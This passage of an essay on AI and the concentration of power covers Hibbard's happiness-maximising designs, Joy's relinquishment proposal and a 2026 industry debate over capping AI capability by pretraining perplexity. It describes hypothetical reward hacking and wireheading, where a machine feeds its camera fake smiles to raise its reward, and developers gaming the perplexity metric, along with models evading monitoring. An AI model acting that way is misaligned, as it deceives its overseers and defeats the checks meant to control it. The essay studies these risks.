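In his proposal, the mind would judge people's satisfaction by what they expressed over the long term, so that it would not pander to them with short-lived pleasures. It would have to keep learning how people in general recognise happiness, since people would change. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness, to stop a majority from enjoying the oppression of a minority. Suppose an action gives nine people one unit of satisfaction each, while a tenth person loses five. A simple sum gives +4, but if losses count double, the result is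 9 − 10 = −1, and the mind would not take the action.

Hibbard also saw that such a mind might kill hopelessly unhappy people to raise the total. He therefore wanted it to count every dead person as maximally unhappy. This would prevent the killings, but the mind might then keep dying patients alive against their wishes. He added that it should take more computing power only if its own model of the world predicted a net gain in other people's happiness, but this leaves the decision to the mind that the rule is meant to restrain.

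The contract would make very unequal minds less dangerous, but it would not spread power out. One enormous mind could keep to its terms while making every important decision. The contract also requires someone who can inspect and change the motives of anyone who wants more intelligence. Billionaires might not agree to let a government do this to them, and whoever did it would have a great deal of power. Hibbard expected democratic politics to settle such matters, since the most technically advanced countries were democracies. That assumption was easier to make in 2008 than it is now, when Chinese developers are only months behind American ones.

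### Why he gave up his first design

Hibbard's earliest proposal, in a 2001 column for a computer graphics magazine, relied on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to do whatever brings it reward. A simple machine would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and movements. More intelligent machines would then get a reward when people seemed happy. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might earn more of this reward by filling the solar system with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

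Hibbard defended his approach for several years. Then in September 2012, according to Hibbard's list of his own work, he published a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. A paper he had published that May shows what was wrong with such designs. In simplified form, a reinforcement learner chooses the actions that it expects to give the largest value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r is the reward signal it receives at each step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula refers to actual people. If the machine could feed its own camera a film of people laughing, r would rise and it would have done exactly what its designers built it to do. This is the wireheading problem.

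In the design that replaced it, the machine instead chooses the actions with the largest expected value of

u(s₁) + γu(s₂) + γ²u(s₃) + …,

where s is the state of the world according to the machine's own model and u measures how good that state is. A machine that understands what a camera is knows that the film would not make anyone happier. Its model would give the trick a low value, so it would have no reason to play it.

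This improvement solves only part of the problem. A machine could still make people truly satisfied by changing their brains so that almost anything satisfied them. The 2008 contract also describes minds as reinforcement learners, so its engineering needs the same correction, although its political principle does not depend on that design. Hibbard also believed for about a decade in a way of choosing a machine's motives that would probably have failed, which weakens his argument that an elite with AI was a greater danger than AI itself.

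### Openness

Hibbard also wanted the public to know what AI developers were doing. He presented a paper, *Open Source AI*, in 2008, called for more transparency in a 2015 article, and published a petition for it in 2016. In 2017 he criticised the Asilomar principles, a list of guidelines for AI, for not requiring developers to reveal the purpose of their most advanced systems and how they work. He was still submitting articles on the subject to newspapers in 2023. He wrote in 2016 that he had long thought the social and political dangers of AI were more serious than the technical ones.

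Transparency is a good defense against those dangers. Voters can't object to a system that manipulates them if they don't know it exists, and a plotter who wants secretly loyal machines needs to keep other people from inspecting them. However, readers of Hibbard's 2016 article objected that open-source AI would show malicious or careless people how to build something dangerous. He published a reply, but the objection has since become stronger. People can already use open-weight models to turn security fixes into working attacks, and a future model might help someone make a biological weapon.

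Much of the disagreement goes away if people separate the kinds of openness. A company can tell everybody what its system is for and what rules it follows without letting anyone download it. The company can also let independent inspectors examine the training data and test the system for hidden loyalties. Publishing the system itself spreads power the most and carries the most risk of misuse.

Even full openness would leave large inequalities. Hibbard's list quotes Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, as saying in about 2017 that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so and that data was the real barrier. Today computing power is at least as large a barrier. A citizen who could read all of a company's code would still not have its data centres. She would know more about what the company could do to her, but that knowledge is useful mainly if courts or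 voters can still stop the company.

### Giving up the technology

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to avoid the problem altogether. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in 2000, he called for "relinquishment", which meant that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and stop seeking certain kinds of knowledge. He was worried about genetic engineering, tiny self-copying machines and intelligent robots. His essay quotes a passage predicting that a small elite will control the machines and that everyone else will no longer be needed for work. Joy was disturbed that he saw some merit in its reasoning, because the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

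Joy's main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States unilaterally gave up in 1969, before most countries agreed to a ban. This shows that governments sometimes renounce a powerful technology. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI would be harder to give up, since it is also useful for treating diseases and earning money.

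Hibbard rejected a general ban because he thought people's desires for health, long life and less work were too strong, and he worried that a ban would provoke a backlash in favour of no rules at all. He wanted regulated development, noting that nobody would allow complete freedom to experiment with nuclear weapons. But he favoured banning intelligent weapons, on the model of the treaties against chemical and biological ones. This is perhaps the most useful part of his programme, because a ban on robot armies alone would preserve most of AI's benefits and protect the check on power that has mattered most. It would still be difficult to verify, because civilian machines such as delivery drones can also carry bombs.

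In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued against trying to stop the development of superintelligence, because doing so would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and even that might fail. Such a regime would itself concentrate power, since a body able to watch every data centre in the world and shut down any of them would be a large step towards a singleton.

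### The 2026 proposal to limit AI relative to people

By late 2026 the two OpenAI leaders had become much more willing to consider limits. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he expected AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027 and feared that safety work would not keep up.

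Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles, that there should be limits on how much more intelligent AI becomes than people and that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

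For a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each word or part of a word that actually comes next, in a text with N of them, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers often report its logarithm, which is called the pretraining loss because they measure it after a model has learned to predict text and before it has had much other training.

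Perplexity can rank similar models against one another, but it can't show how far any of them surpasses people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models, which were far less able than people in most other ways.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which models go through afterwards to become better at tasks such as programming and science. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

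| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan also said that developers could worsen a model's perplexity score without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd but clear example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any word containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

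Kaplan still worried that a limit on pretraining would make companies put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unintended goals. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' abilities once all their training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

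Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, because developers could amend it once they had a shared standard. They worry more that researchers inside the companies would keep finding better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that later broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could then make up most of the lost progress very quickly.

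### Whether limits on AI would make people more equal

Limits of this kind fit Hibbard's original worry quite well. If no machine were far beyond human understanding, people could still follow its reasoning and take part in decisions, and no company could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by building a much greater mind. But the limits would do little about a ruler with machines of ordinary ability. They restrict how capable each machine is, not how many copies a person can run or whose orders the copies follow, so a ruler could have a million obedient police robots that are all well below the limit.

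A fixed ceiling on AI capabilities would let followers catch up, since the leaders would have to wait there, but slowing progress might not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the Americans. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have less to copy and would slow down too. The essay also suggests that the real gap might grow if American companies kept developing at full speed but delayed their releases.

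Delayed releases would also increase the inequality between a company's staff and everyone else. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. They may be right, and withholding such a model from the public may well be responsible, but the company still has it. The best safeguard would be to restrict the company's own use as well. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it has promised not to use a new frontier model to research improvements to later models until 14 days after the new model's training ends. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, suggested that Congress consider requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

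The rules could also protect the largest companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big developers can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger and hurt smaller firms* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar concern that a slowdown could strengthen the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. Rules that applied only above a high level of capability would answer much of this criticism, since most small firms would never reach it. But the leaders' closest competitors, which do the most to keep them in check, would still have to meet the full cost.

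Enforcement is weak so far. The leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September 2026, but by the beginning of December Congress had passed no new law. Voluntary limits bind the companies that already want to be careful, and a law could bind the rest. But a law would also give governments more control over the most powerful AI, and nonplus thought heads of government were involved in most of the risk of a takeover. Legislators could reduce that danger by applying the same limits and inspections to military and government systems, an issue the companies' proposals leave largely unsettled.

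Altman and Brockman's idea that the limit should rise with human ability would be harder to apply if that ability rose unevenly. If regulators measured ability by the most capable people, a few enhanced humans could raise the limit enough to allow machines that nobody else understood. Measuring it by an ordinary adult would avoid this, but would not limit the enhanced people themselves. Hibbard's contract would cover them, but only if someone could check what they valued.
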